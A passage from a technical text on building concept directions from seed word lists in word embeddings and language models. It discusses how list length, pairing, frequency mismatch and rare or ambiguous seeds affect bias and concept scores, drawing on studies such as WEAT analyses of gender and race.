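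These figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer lists could still add. If the quirks of single pairs are unrelated to the survey ratings, the correlation should grow with the square root of the formula above:

$$\rho_n=\rho_\infty\sqrt{\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}} .$$

Fitting this to correlations of 0.2 for one pair and 0.53 for 42 pairs gives $r\approx0.12$ and $\rho_\infty\approx0.57$, and predicts about 0.44 for ten pairs. Adding similar pairs without limit would therefore raise the correlation by only about 0.04. The rest of the gap to a perfect correlation must have other causes. Survey respondents and book authors may have different associations, and the ratings contain noise. The survey also asked about "working class" and "upper class", while the seeds are mostly about money. The seeds share this error, so adding more words about money would not correct it.

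The number of pairs also matters less than the concept they represent. In the same embedding, ten gender pairs reached a correlation of 0.76 with the gender ratings, well above the correlation for class, which used 42 pairs.

The clearest curve for a language model comes from robotics. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, control a robot's facial expressions with emotion scores that they read from a language model's final hidden state as it writes. They need three axes: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (weak to in control). They build each axis in four steps:

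1. Rank the words of the NRC-VAD lexicon, a large list of English words with human ratings on these three scales, by how extreme they are on one scale.
2. Keep only words that the model's tokenizer treats as a single token, and take the top $N$ at each end.
3. Average the corresponding rows of the unembedding matrix for each end.
4. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1.

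To choose $N$, they built axes for six language models using 10 to 80 words per pole. They then scored 300 other words from the lexicon and compared the ranking with the human ratings. The valence, arousal and dominance axes were all unstable at small $N$, improved as $N$ grew and levelled off at about 50 words per pole. At 50, the rank correlations were 0.76 to 0.84 for valence, 0.65 to 0.83 for arousal and 0.57 to 0.71 for dominance.

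The shape of Liu and colleagues' curve agrees with the arithmetic. In the illustration, the cosine with $\Delta$ rises from 0.75 for ten seeds to 0.93 for 50, and then only to 0.95 for 80. But the experiment differs from the example of the two imagined researchers. The shaded band around the curve shows the range across six models, not across alternative seed lists. Each list also contains all the shorter ones, so no two are independent. The words are added in order of extremity, each milder than those before it. Going from 10 to 80 therefore reduces the noise but also brings the poles closer together, so the best $N$ depends on how quickly a lexicon runs out of extreme words. Fifty is a sensible starting point for this lexicon and method, but there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

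In one check they did change the seeds, rebuilding the axes for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the six models, from Chinese words instead of English ones. The correlation for valence hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.82, but the correlation for arousal rose from 0.67 to 0.80. If the test words were the same, the choice of seed list affected the correlation for arousal about as much as the choice among the six models, even with 50 words per pole. But the test words may have been Chinese too, which would make the comparison only rough.

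### Poles that lie close together

The cosine in the formula depends on $nD/t$, so poles half as far apart, with a quarter of the squared distance $D$, need four times as many seeds for the same stability. In the illustration, reducing $D$ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the number of seeds per pole needed to reach a cosine of 0.86 from 50 to 200.

Antoniak and Mimno examined closeness with artificial seed sets. They made each set from a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, then paired the sets. For each pair of sets, they computed the cosine between the two means and the share of variance in the word-pair differences explained by their first principal component. In an embedding of Wikipedia articles, these two measures had a correlation of −0.67, so a single direction tended to explain less of the differences between closer sets. This is expected because each word-pair difference is the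 sum of $\Delta$, the difference between the set means, and deviations specific to those words. When $\Delta$ is short, the deviations make up most of the difference.

Antoniak and Mimno reported similar trends in their other corpora, but van der Togt and colleagues found no such trend in either collection of Goodreads reviews when they replicated the work. They did find in all four corpora that close sets are harder to separate when the whole vocabulary is ranked along the direction, which is what Antoniak and Mimno's coherence score measures. The general point about closeness is therefore safer than the figure of −0.67, which comes from one corpus and one statistic.

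Real lists are harder to compare in this way. Antoniak and Mimno highlight two published attempts to contrast Black and white Americans. One uses first names and the other uses roles, such as "musician" and "criminal" against "manager" and "farmer". The names lie closer together, and their first component explains less of the variance. But the lists of roles have only five and six words, while the lists of names have about 60 each. With $n$ pairs, the first component always explains at least $1/n$ of the variance, which is 20% for five pairs and under 2% for 60. Some of the difference may therefore come from the length of the lists. A better separation also would not make the roles a better measure of race, because they are stereotypes.

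The most extreme case in their collection needs no statistics. An earlier study of stereotypes used one list of 20 surnames for Black Americans and another list of 20 for white Americans. The lists share 19 names. All of these cancel in the subtraction, and what remains is

$$d=\frac{v_{\text{howard}}-v_{\text{nelson}}}{20}.$$

A researcher who scored words with this direction would seem to have 40 seeds but would be measuring the difference between "Howard" and "Nelson".

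### Pairing

*Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) lists the number of seed pairs, their order and how researchers combine them among the choices that strongly affect a direction's quality. The effect of order depends on the formula. A difference of means is the same however the seeds are paired, but a principal component can change because it depends on the difference within each pair.

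Four words are enough to show how. Let $g$ be the gender difference and $f$ whatever distinguishes words for relatives from pronouns, and suppose that the two are at right angles:

$$\text{she}=\tfrac12 g,\quad \text{he}=-\tfrac12 g,\quad \text{mother}=\tfrac12 g+f,\quad \text{father}=-\tfrac12 g+f .$$

The natural pairs, she–he and mother–father, both have the difference $g$, and the first principal component is gender. If the partners change places, the differences become

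$$\text{mother}-\text{he}=g+f,\qquad \text{she}-\text{father}=g-f .$$

Their mean is still $g$. But the principal component maximises the sum of squares, which for a unit vector $u$ is now

$$\bigl(u\cdot(g+f)\bigr)^2+\bigl(u\cdot(g-f)\bigr)^2=2(u\cdot g)^2+2(u\cdot f)^2 .$$

The solution is the longer of $g$ and $f$. If words for relatives differ from pronouns more than women's words differ from men's, the "gender direction" separates words for relatives from pronouns instead.

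Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the words among the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues in an embedding of *New York Times* articles. With the original pairs, one component dominated, with "herself", "her" and "she" near one end and "himself" and "his" near the other. With the shuffled pairs, no component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" appeared together at the same end. Van der Togt and colleagues repeated the test. When they used the shuffled pairs to re-rank the words that had ranked highest and lowest with the original pairs, "she" and "his" were next to each other at the top.

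Other concepts gave other results:

| Seed pairs | Effect of shuffling on the first component |
|---|---|
| Gender (she–he, woman–man and eight others) | It no longer dominates |
| Social class (rich–poor, luxury–cheap and six others) | It explains more variance than before |
| Chinese and Hispanic surnames | No significant difference |

The surnames are the easiest to explain. No Chinese surname has a natural Hispanic partner, so the original order was already arbitrary, and shuffling replaced one arbitrary pairing with another. (The caption of the chart calls this panel "pleasantness", but the panel's title and the word list are both surnames.)

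The four-word example suggests why shuffling the social class pairs increased the variance explained by the first component. Some of the seeds describe people ("needy") and others describe prices ("inexpensive"). The original pairs mostly match words of the same kind, as in expensive–inexpensive. Shuffled pairs such as richest–inexpensive mix the two kinds, so the differences contain a contrast between people and prices, which the first component may capture. Nobody has checked this for the class pairs, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a larger explained variance as proof of a better direction.

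For each concept, Antoniak and Mimno list only one shuffled order for the variance results, and their error bars show variation across resampled articles, not across shuffles. The shuffles left two of the ten gender pairs (mother–father and female–male) and two of the eight class pairs intact. A different shuffle might have had a larger or smaller effect.

Matching seeds can also help a difference of means, though the benefit comes from choosing the words and not from the order in which the computer subtracts them. "Mother" and "father" share a deviation towards family life. If a researcher includes both, it cancels, while "mother" and "guy" would leave it in. Write $q$ for the average dot product of the deviations of two partners. The formula becomes

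$$\cos(d,d')\approx\frac{D}{D+2(t-q)/n},$$

so partners that share most of their quirks have the same effect as a much longer unmatched list.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, provide figures from which one can estimate the size of this benefit. They took 40 relations between words with up to 50 pairs each, such as singular and plural or country and capital. For each relation they computed the average cosine between pair differences, first with the true partners and then with shuffled ones. Shuffled pairs still have parallel differences if the two classes of words lie in separate regions, so the comparison isolates what the matching adds. In the Google News embedding they found:

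| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular and plural, for instance) | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 |
| Facts about the world (country and capital, for instance) | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Synonyms, antonyms and similar | 0.031 | 0.015 |

For inflection, the formula implies that true partners share about 70% of their deviations, and that an unmatched list would need more than three times as many words to be equally stable. For facts about the world, partners share only about 17%, so matching adds little, and most of the parallelism comes from countries lying in one region of the embedding space and capitals in another. The values in the last row are low because the antonym pairs are of many kinds, and there is no reason for the difference between "hot" and "cold" to be parallel to the one between "rich"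 and "poor". The low values therefore do not mean that antonyms are useless as seeds.

Fournier and colleagues also tested the embedding tables of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. They measured how well the cosines separate true from shuffled pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. BERT scored 0.82 and GPT-2 0.65 for inflection, but only 0.57 and 0.51 for facts about the world. A researcher who takes seed vectors from such a table should not rely on matched pairs to cancel much when the concept is not grammatical.

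When Kozlowski and colleagues re-paired their 42 rich and 42 poor words at random, the correlation with the survey was on average only marginally lower. Re-pairing cannot change a plain average of differences when all 42 pairs are used, so the small loss presumably comes from the selections with fewer pairs, where randomly matched words no longer cancel each other's idiosyncrasies. Averaging all the rich words and all the poor words before subtracting gave similar results, as expected, because the two formulas are nearly equivalent.

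## Frequency mismatch between seed sets

The seeds at one pole are often more common words than those at the other. People use positive words more than negative ones, so pleasant seeds tend to be more common than unpleasant ones. In English Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Word vectors contain information about word frequency, so subtracting one pole's mean from the other's leaves a frequency difference in the concept direction that is unrelated to pleasantness or gender. This is a shared seed error, so longer lists of the same kind don't reduce it, but researchers can detect it in advance by comparing word counts.

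Frequency can distort a score because it affects how long the seeds' vectors are, and also because it affects where they point.

### Unequal vector lengths

Ethayarajh and colleagues analyse the effect of length in their Proposition 1. They take a WEAT word score with a single seed at each pole, $x$ and $y$, and a word $w$ that the corpus associates equally with both. If a word2vec model reproduced the statistics of its corpus perfectly, and under some further idealised conditions, the inner products (another name for dot products) $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot y$ would be equal. Call their common value $h$. The score is then

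$$\cos(w,x)-\cos(w,y)=\frac{h}{\lVert w\rVert}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert y\rVert}\right).$$

The proof also assumes, on the basis of earlier work, that a vector's squared length depends linearly on the logarithm of the word's probability:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2=\alpha_1\log p(x)+\alpha_2 .$$

Seeds of unequal frequency then have unequal lengths, and a word with no lean at all gets a score other than zero.

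Suppose $h$ is 2, $w$ has length 2, and the seeds have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20, a gap of 0.05. This is about one standard deviation of the cosine-based scores that Zhang and colleagues computed for common words in the Google News embedding (0.053), even though the corpus associates the word equally with both seeds.

According to the proposition, the score is zero only if the two seeds are equally frequent. The formula allows one exception, $h=0$. Most words have little to do with any given seed, but in word2vec this does not make their inner product with it zero. Word2vec learns by contrasting each real pair of neighbouring words with a number of random pairs. Under the same idealised conditions, the inner product of two words is proportional to their pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus the logarithm of the number of random pairs per real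 pair. PMI is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance, so it is zero for unrelated words. With five random pairs for each real one, unrelated words have an inner product proportional to $-\log 5$, so the exception does not apply to them. Words with a positive $h$ lean towards the seed with the shorter vector, but a negative $h$ reverses the error, so those words lean towards the seed with the longer vector.

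The assumption about length is shakier than the rest of the proof. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015), Wilson and Schakel altered a training corpus to vary one property of a word at a time. Word2vec vectors grew longer with frequency when the mixture of neighbouring words stayed the same, but shrank when the neighbours became more random. Common words in real text tend to have varied neighbours, so the two effects oppose each other. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) reports that, in a corpus of physics papers, length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Most seed words occur more often than that, so the more common of two seeds could easily have the shorter vector. The formula for the gap holds regardless of why the lengths differ, so it is safer to look up the lengths than to infer them from word counts.

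### Frequency as a direction

Scaling every vector to length 1 does not remove information about word frequency. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, did this to word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and found that the two directions in which the vectors varied most were both closely associated with frequency.

A simplified model shows what this does to a score. Suppose that frequency varies along a single unit vector $q$, and write $f(w)=w\cdot q$ for a word's position on it, measured from the average word, so that common words have positive values and rare words negative ones. The difference of pole means then contains $(\bar f^{+}-\bar f^{-})\,q$, and the score of $w$ contains the unwanted term

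$$(\bar f^{+}-\bar f^{-})\,f(w).$$

The first factor depends on the seeds and the second on the word being scored. If the positive seeds are more common than the negative ones, common words shift towards the positive pole and rare words shift away from it. Matching the two seed sets on frequency makes the term zero for every word. Scoring only words of similar frequency leaves an error that is roughly equal for all of them, so their ranking stays the same but the zero point shifts.

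A WEAT compares two concept directions, so the unwanted term in the numerator of its effect size depends on two mismatches:

$$(\bar f_{T_1}-\bar f_{T_2})(\bar f_{A}-\bar f_{B}).$$

It is zero if either the two target sets or the two attribute sets match in frequency.

### Black names on Twitter

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found a case in which both pairs of lists differed in frequency. They wanted to know whether the language of a region reflects its racial attitudes. From tweets posted between 2010 and 2014 they kept 1.12 billion, after removing retweets, from 214 US metropolitan areas with at least 500,000 tweets each. They first trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas. For each area they then continued the training on 500,000 local tweets and ran a WEAT on the result, with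 European-American and African-American names as targets and pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus in the same areas: Implicit Association Test results, self-reported warmth towards white and Black Americans, two survey measures of attitudes, and residential segregation. The table gives standardised regression coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations by which one variable changes when the other changes by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks $p<0.05$.

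| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

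All five associations remained significant with the standard controls for poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and region, but none did after controlling for the Black names' share of all occurrences of names from the two lists.

Van Loon and colleagues give an explanation that fits the product above. Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, so common names end up closer to the pleasant words and rare names closer to the unpleasant ones. In areas where few Black people live, Twitter users seldom mention the Black names, so the WEAT score looks more anti-Black regardless of what they write about them. This also explains why the scores in the table rise with implicit bias but fall with racial resentment.

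The paper's title says the associations hold "only via Name Frequency", which is stronger than the table supports. Controlling for name frequency removes about three-quarters of the coefficient for implicit bias, but a little over half for explicit bias and just over a third for segregation. The segregation coefficient is −0.12 under both the standard controls and the control for name frequency, but it is significant only under the first because the estimate is less precise under the second.

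A regression also can't prove that the cause lies in the embedding. Name frequency closely follows the Black share of the population, and people in areas with few Black residents might really write about them differently. Controlling directly for population share left two associations significant, while controlling for name frequency left none, which counts against this explanation. But settling the question requires a text with no real associations.

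### Scores in shuffled text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) put all the words of English Wikipedia in random order. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but makes its neighbours random, so any gender association that remains must come from the method. They used eight female and eight male seeds, trained word2vec and GloVe on five shuffled versions, and averaged each word's five scores.

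With both GloVe and word2vec, common words leaned male, and the more common the word, the stronger the lean. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec. Embeddings trained on the original Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, as did pretrained GloVe vectors, in which roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male and rarer words leaned female. The male seeds are about three times as common as the female seeds. This mismatch causes the lean, and the frequency of each scored word determines which way it leans.

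In the shuffled text, words that occurred about 10,000 times or more had a large lean relative to the spread of scores among words of similar frequency. Only about 5% of the vocabulary is that common, but it includes most of the everyday words that a social scientist would want to score. Shuffling removes all real associations, which presumably makes the spread of scores narrower than in ordinary text, so the experiment shows that the distortion exists but not how much it matters in practice.

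In the companion study, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues instead changed the frequency of one seed. They measured gender with only "she" and "he" and deleted random sentences containing "he" until it appeared a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. The frequency of "she" hardly changed, and because the deletions were random, the remaining uses of "he" were typical. They then scored 4,384 words with three kinds of embedding. The third was FastText, which is related to word2vec but also uses parts of words.

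| Embedding | What happened to the scores as "he" became rarer |
|---|---|
| GloVe | Common words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he" |
| word2vec | Common words moved towards "she", and the rest hardly moved |
| FastText | Words of every frequency moved towards "she", until all of them scored as female |

With GloVe, "war", "battle" and "art" could become more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could become more male than "wrestler". The pairs (african, european) and (rich, poor) gave similar results when the researchers varied the frequency of "european" or "poor". The product formula matches the GloVe results well but not the FastText results. The formula predicts that common and rare words move in opposite directions, which did not happen with FastText.

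At the extreme, "she" was about 300 times as common as "he", whereas in Wikipedia "he" is naturally a little over three times as common as "she". The mismatch will therefore affect a typical gender study less than these examples suggest, but frequency gaps can be much larger in studies that compare names, minority groups or time periods.

Valentini and colleagues trained 78 embeddings on shuffled text with different window sizes, numbers of random pairs and other options, and similarity depended on frequency in all of them. Replacing the cosine with a measure based on straight-line distance did not remove this dependence. They did not vary GloVe's weighting function, which gives frequent word pairs more influence during training. *Dialectograms* (2023), which compares how different communities use the same words, reports that removing or inverting this function eliminated a spurious correlation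 between frequency and differences in usage. Whether this would also correct gender scores is an open question.

### Matching the seeds

Valentini and colleagues suggest the most direct remedy, which is to match the average frequencies of the two seed sets. Frequency then has no systematic effect on the sign of a score.

Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that gender seeds already largely met this condition, because words such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" occur about equally often in most corpora. In Wikipedia, "boy" and "girl" do occur about equally often, but "man" is nearly twice as common as "woman". For the full lists of eight words, the geometric mean of the male counts is 3.1 times that of the female counts (an arithmetic mean would mostly reflect "he" and "his"). Keeping only the five pairs of nouns and adjectives, from woman–man to female–male, reduces the ratio to about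 1.3.

Removing the pronouns improves the frequency match, but two of the five remaining pairs are words for relatives, so the direction may measure family life more than before. Matching the averages also assumes that frequency has a steady effect on the vectors, yet vector length can rise and then fall as frequency increases. Matching word by word is safer but leaves fewer words to choose from. The counts have to come from the corpus the embedding was trained on, because a word's frequency can differ greatly between news and tweets.

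Another option is to duplicate documents that contain the rarer seeds before training. Valentini and colleagues warn that balancing many seeds at once is difficult by either method.

Names are the hardest seed words to match on frequency, since a minority's names are rare in most text. But if the frequency effect on the WEAT is the product of the frequency gap between the sets of names and the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant words, matching only the pleasant and unpleasant words would remove it. Van Loon and colleagues did not try this, and it would be a simple test of their explanation.

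### Other scores and statistical controls

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose their own remedy, RIPA, which does not normalise the word vectors. In the worked example, the inner products with the two seed vectors are both 2, so their difference and the RIPA score are both zero, whatever the lengths of the seed vectors. RIPA therefore completely removes the error in Proposition 1.

RIPA does not remove the frequency direction $q$. If "he" and "she" lie at different points along $q$, their inner products with a common word will differ even when the word has no gender association. A RIPA score can also range from $-\lVert w\rVert$ to $\lVert w\rVert$, so words with longer vectors can get larger scores, and the frequency of the scored word affects the score through the length of its vector. In GloVe, the RIPA score also contains a bias term for each seed, which GloVe learns in training, and the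 seeds' frequencies cancel only if these terms equal the logarithms of the seeds' counts.

A more radical solution is to do without vectors and count. The PMI-based score that Valentini and colleagues tested is the difference between a word's PMI with the seeds in $A$ and its PMI with those in $B$, which simplifies to

$$\log\frac{P(w\mid A)}{P(w\mid B)},$$

where $P(w\mid A)$ is the probability of finding $w$ near a seed from $A$. Imagine that a corpus has one million word positions near female seeds and three million near male seeds, and that "nurse" fills 200 of the first and 300 of the second. It occurs more often near male seeds, but the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001, so the score is $\log 2$ towards female. Dividing by the number of positions takes out the frequency of the seeds. In shuffled Wikipedia this score showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a slight lean towards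 male at every level.

The PMI-based score is noisy for rare words and registers only words that appear near the seeds. An embedding can also relate words that seldom occur together but have similar neighbours. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two kinds of association in Wikipedia, using RIPA for the embedding and an average over ten gender pairs. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the counts (−0.063) but male in the embedding (0.162), while "nurse" leaned female in both, more strongly in the embedding (−1.047) than in the counts (−0.190). PMI is a good check on an embedding score, but it can measure something different. It also gives a number for each word rather than a vector, so an engineer can't use it to steer a model.

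The last remedy is to measure the mismatch and include it in a regression, as van Loon and colleagues recommend. This works if a study compares many corpora, each with its own score and seed frequencies. In a single corpus, the seed mismatch is one fixed number, so a regression can only remove the trend in scores with word frequency. That would also remove any real association that correlates with frequency, for example if the corpus described common occupations in more masculine terms.

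### Token frequency in language models

The embedding tables of language models also contain frequency information, but the word2vec results do not necessarily apply to them, and the relation between vector length and frequency can even be reversed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes the same tendency in the unembedding matrix, where tokens that a model is less likely to produce have longer vectors.

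The relation between vector length and word frequency also depends on the matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots length against frequency for two versions of the language model OLMo-1B early in training. In the version with separate input and unembedding matrices, the input vectors all had similar lengths, while the length of the unembedding vectors increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. The version with a single matrix for input and output showed a similar pattern to the unembedding matrix. The separate input matrix had barely changed from its random starting values by then, so its pattern may be different in a fully trained model.

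If frequent tokens do have shorter vectors, a word whose inner products with two seeds are equal and positive leans towards the more common seed, the reverse of what Proposition 1 implies. Rare seeds, with their longer vectors, would also dominate a plain average of raw vectors. Valentini and colleagues found that static embeddings such as word2vec make frequent words look too similar to one another, but *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) addresses the opposite problem in models such as BERT, where cosines between activations understate the similarity of frequent words.

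The finding that frequency corresponds to a direction carries over better to language models. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a token's average output probability from its vector. Unembedding vectors explained 86% of the variance in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 88% in GPT-J, while input embeddings explained 81% and 66%, respectively. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to predict the logarithm of token counts in a large text collection. Across 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, one direction in the unembedding matrix explained 75% to 92% of the variance.

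The method of Liu, Arora and colleagues also provides a simple test for seed sets. Ordinary least squares finds a vector $\phi$ whose dot product with each token's vector comes as close as possible to the logarithm of the token's probability, up to a constant. If seeds come from the same matrix, the constant cancels in the subtraction and

$$d\cdot\phi\approx\overline{\log p}^{\,+}-\overline{\log p}^{\,-}.$$

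The right-hand side is the gap in average log frequency between the two seed sets. Seeds with matched frequencies therefore give a direction nearly perpendicular to $\phi$, and any mismatch tilts the direction towards common or rare tokens.

This tilt can affect what a model writes. In Llama-3.2-3B, Liu, Arora and colleagues varied $\phi$ in the final vector, just before the model scores the next tokens. Increasing $\phi$ moved the predictions steadily towards the corpus's overall token frequencies, and decreasing it moved them away. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. A direction built from pleasant and unpleasant seeds could therefore make output more pleasant and also make it use more common words. The experiment does not show how strong this effect would be for a real seed set, or for a direction added in an earlier layer, where later layers can still change the result.

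## Rare, ambiguous and multi-token seeds

Two seed sets with the same average frequency can still be a poor choice if their words are rare. A rare word's vector depends on which few sentences contained the word and on the random initialization of training. Other seeds are common but have more than one meaning, and a language model may split a seed into several tokens, so the seed has no single vector.

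### Rare words

Du and colleagues measured how much scores vary when only the random starting point of training changes. They compared each word's scores across their 32 training runs with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if the runs agree and close to 0 if they don't. Most words scored above 0.6. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, about one word in 10,000 fell below 0.5 among common English words, compared with one in 1,000 in the full vocabulary. A regression then showed which properties of a word go with reliable scores:

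| Property of the scored word | Standardised coefficient | Loss of explained variance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of its vector | 0.046 | 10.2 points |
| Length of its vector | −0.012 | 4.6 points |
| Log frequency | 0.006 | 2.8 points |
| Log number of senses | −0.001 | 0.02 points |

Stability here is the average cosine between a word's vectors from different runs, after rotating the runs to align them. As expected, a word whose vector changes little between runs gets steady scores. Rare words tend to have unstable vectors, so stability probably accounts for much of the effect of frequency, which would explain the small coefficient for frequency.

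These figures describe the words being scored, not the seeds. For seeds, Du and colleagues had only 23 gender pairs, too few for a regression, so they plotted them and found that singular pairs such as (boy, girl) were usually more reliable than their plurals. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so noise in a seed's vector affects a score as much as noise in the scored word's vector, but noise in a seed affects the score of every word compared with it.

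Averaging dilutes this noise, though a rare seed can still do more harm than good. Suppose $n$ seeds deviate from the pole's mean with variance $t$, and a rarer seed deviates with a larger variance $t'$. Adding it changes the variance of the average from $t/n$ to $(nt+t')/(n+1)^2$, which is an increase if

$$t'>\left(2+\frac1n\right)t .$$

A rare word therefore makes a plain average noisier once its variance is a little more than twice that of the others.

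Retraining on the same text understates the problem, because the text is itself a sample. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* estimated how a WEAT result would change if particular documents were removed from the corpus, and checked the estimates by retraining GloVe without those documents. One test compared science and arts words with male and female words in 20 years of *New York Times* articles. The effect size was 1.14, and removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect. Rarer words moved more, and log frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far words moved. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers"; "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their respective lists.

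The method had identified those articles as the most influential. Brunet and colleagues also removed 36 random sets of documents. Only 2 of these removals changed a result significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance, and both were from a small corpus of simplified Wikipedia articles. A rare seed can therefore make a result depend on a few unusual articles, such as a series of profiles of women astronomers, though it doesn't make every result from a large archive fragile.

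Embeddings trained on small corpora are much less stable. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, compared words' ten nearest neighbours across GloVe embeddings trained on different samples of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, ignoring words with fewer than five occurrences. Even in Vietnamese, the most stable of 26 languages, the samples shared on average only about 2.5% of a word's neighbours. Embeddings tended to be less stable for languages that use more prefixes and suffixes, perhaps because each form of a word is then rarer.

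### Missing words

Training programs usually discard words below a minimum count, often five, and the code that builds a direction may skip any seed without a vector. If it gives no warning, the published list will include seeds that were not used to produce the results. Removing a seed with vector $v_k$ from a set of $n$ moves the pole mean by $(\bar v-v_k)/(n-1)$, where $\bar v$ is the mean of the full set.

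A missing seed word at one pole also breaks up a matched pair. If "mother" is missing but "father" is not, their shared association with family life no longer cancels, and words about family score as more male than they should. Dropping "father" as well fixes this.

Rare seed words are the most likely to be missing from the vocabulary, so the missing seeds are not random. A minority's first names, for example, are more likely to be absent than the majority's. One published list can also yield different seed sets in two corpora of different sizes, and comparing the corpora then confounds differences in language with differences in seeds. Using only pairs in which both words occur in every corpus avoids this but shortens the list. Lucy and colleagues kept an axis of GloVe vectors only if at least three adjectives at each pole were in the vocabulary.

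### Ambiguous words

A static vector is roughly an average of the vectors that a word's separate senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. The invented example of pleasantness and schools can show the effect. "Honor", which is also on the WEAT's pleasant list, usually means esteem, but American schools have honor rolls and honor students. Put "honor" in the place of "rainbow". Let its esteem sense have the vector (2, −2), the same as "rainbow", and its school sense the vector (2, 7). If a share $p$ of its occurrences have the school sense, its vector is

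$$(1-p)(2,-2)+p\,(2,7)=(2,\;9p-2).$$

The pleasantness direction becomes $(6,3p)$, and its dot product with "exam" is $12p-6$. With no school uses, "exam" scores −6, as it did with "rainbow". At $p=2/3$ it scores +2, as it did with "diploma". The same seed list gives both scores because the corpus differs. In general, an unwanted sense $s'$ with share $p$ moves the pole mean by $p(s'-s)/n$, where $s$ is the intended sense. This is $p$ times the shift from replacing a seed.

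Retraining on the same corpus does not reveal the problem, because every run learns the same mixture of senses. That would explain why a word's number of senses made almost no difference to reliability in Du and colleagues' regression. A different sample of text can change the mixture. Burdick and colleagues trained three GloVe models on different parts of English Wikipedia. The nearest neighbours of "rock" were mostly about music in all three models, but "climbing" appeared among them in two and "sedimentary" in one.

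An ambiguous seed does more damage when a method expands the seed set by adding each seed's nearest neighbours. Lucy and colleagues give the example of an axis from "green" to "experienced", where the neighbours of "green" include "red" rather than "inexperienced".

### Mixed lists of names, nouns and pronouns

Even a clear seed can change a direction when it is added to seeds of a different kind. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, examined this with BERT and the earlier model ELMo, which both give each occurrence of a word its own vector. Having many vectors per word let them compute principal components for a list of only two words.

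| Seeds | What the components separated |
|---|---|
| man, woman | Men from women, along the first component |
| man, woman, boy, girl | Adults from children, along the first component |
| man, woman, Mary, John | Names from ordinary nouns, along the first component |
| Mary, John | "Man" from "woman" |
| male, female | Neither "man" from "woman" nor anything else of use |

In the second case, "boy" and "girl" did not separate at all along the supposed gender component. Sedoc and Ungar attribute the result in the last row to usage, because English speakers rarely call people "male" or "female" and tend to use the words for animals or for exceptions to a stereotype, as in "the male model".

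The formula partly explains the results in the second and third rows. Sedoc and Ungar pooled all the vectors, while Bolukbasi and colleagues first subtracted the mean of each pair. The pooled vectors differ in both gender and age, and the first component follows whichever difference is larger, as in the earlier example of shuffled pairs. Subtracting "man" from "woman" and "boy" from "girl" largely removes age, so age has little effect on methods that use differences within pairs, or on a difference of pole means. The failure of "male" and "female" is more worrying because there was only one pair, so a difference between pairs can't explain it.

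Sedoc and Ungar recommend keeping pronouns, names and other kinds of seed in separate lists, computing a correction for each list and then combining the corrections. In a pooled list, hundreds of names would outweigh a few pronouns. Their evidence is a set of plots of a few words, with no numerical score.

### Capitals and plurals

The Google News embedding distinguishes capitals, so "guy" and "Guy" have different vectors. Zhang and colleagues scored the 320 professions with each gender pair and again with its capitalised form, then measured how often the two agreed on whether a profession leans female or male. They used Cohen's kappa, the counterpart of Fleiss' kappa for two sets of answers. With the WEAT word score, some of the results were:

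| Pair | Agreement with its capitalised form |
|---|---|
| she, he | 0.65 |
| woman, man | 0.56 |
| girl, boy | 0.49 |
| mary, john | 0.32 |
| daughter, son | 0.28 |
| gal, guy | 0.03 |
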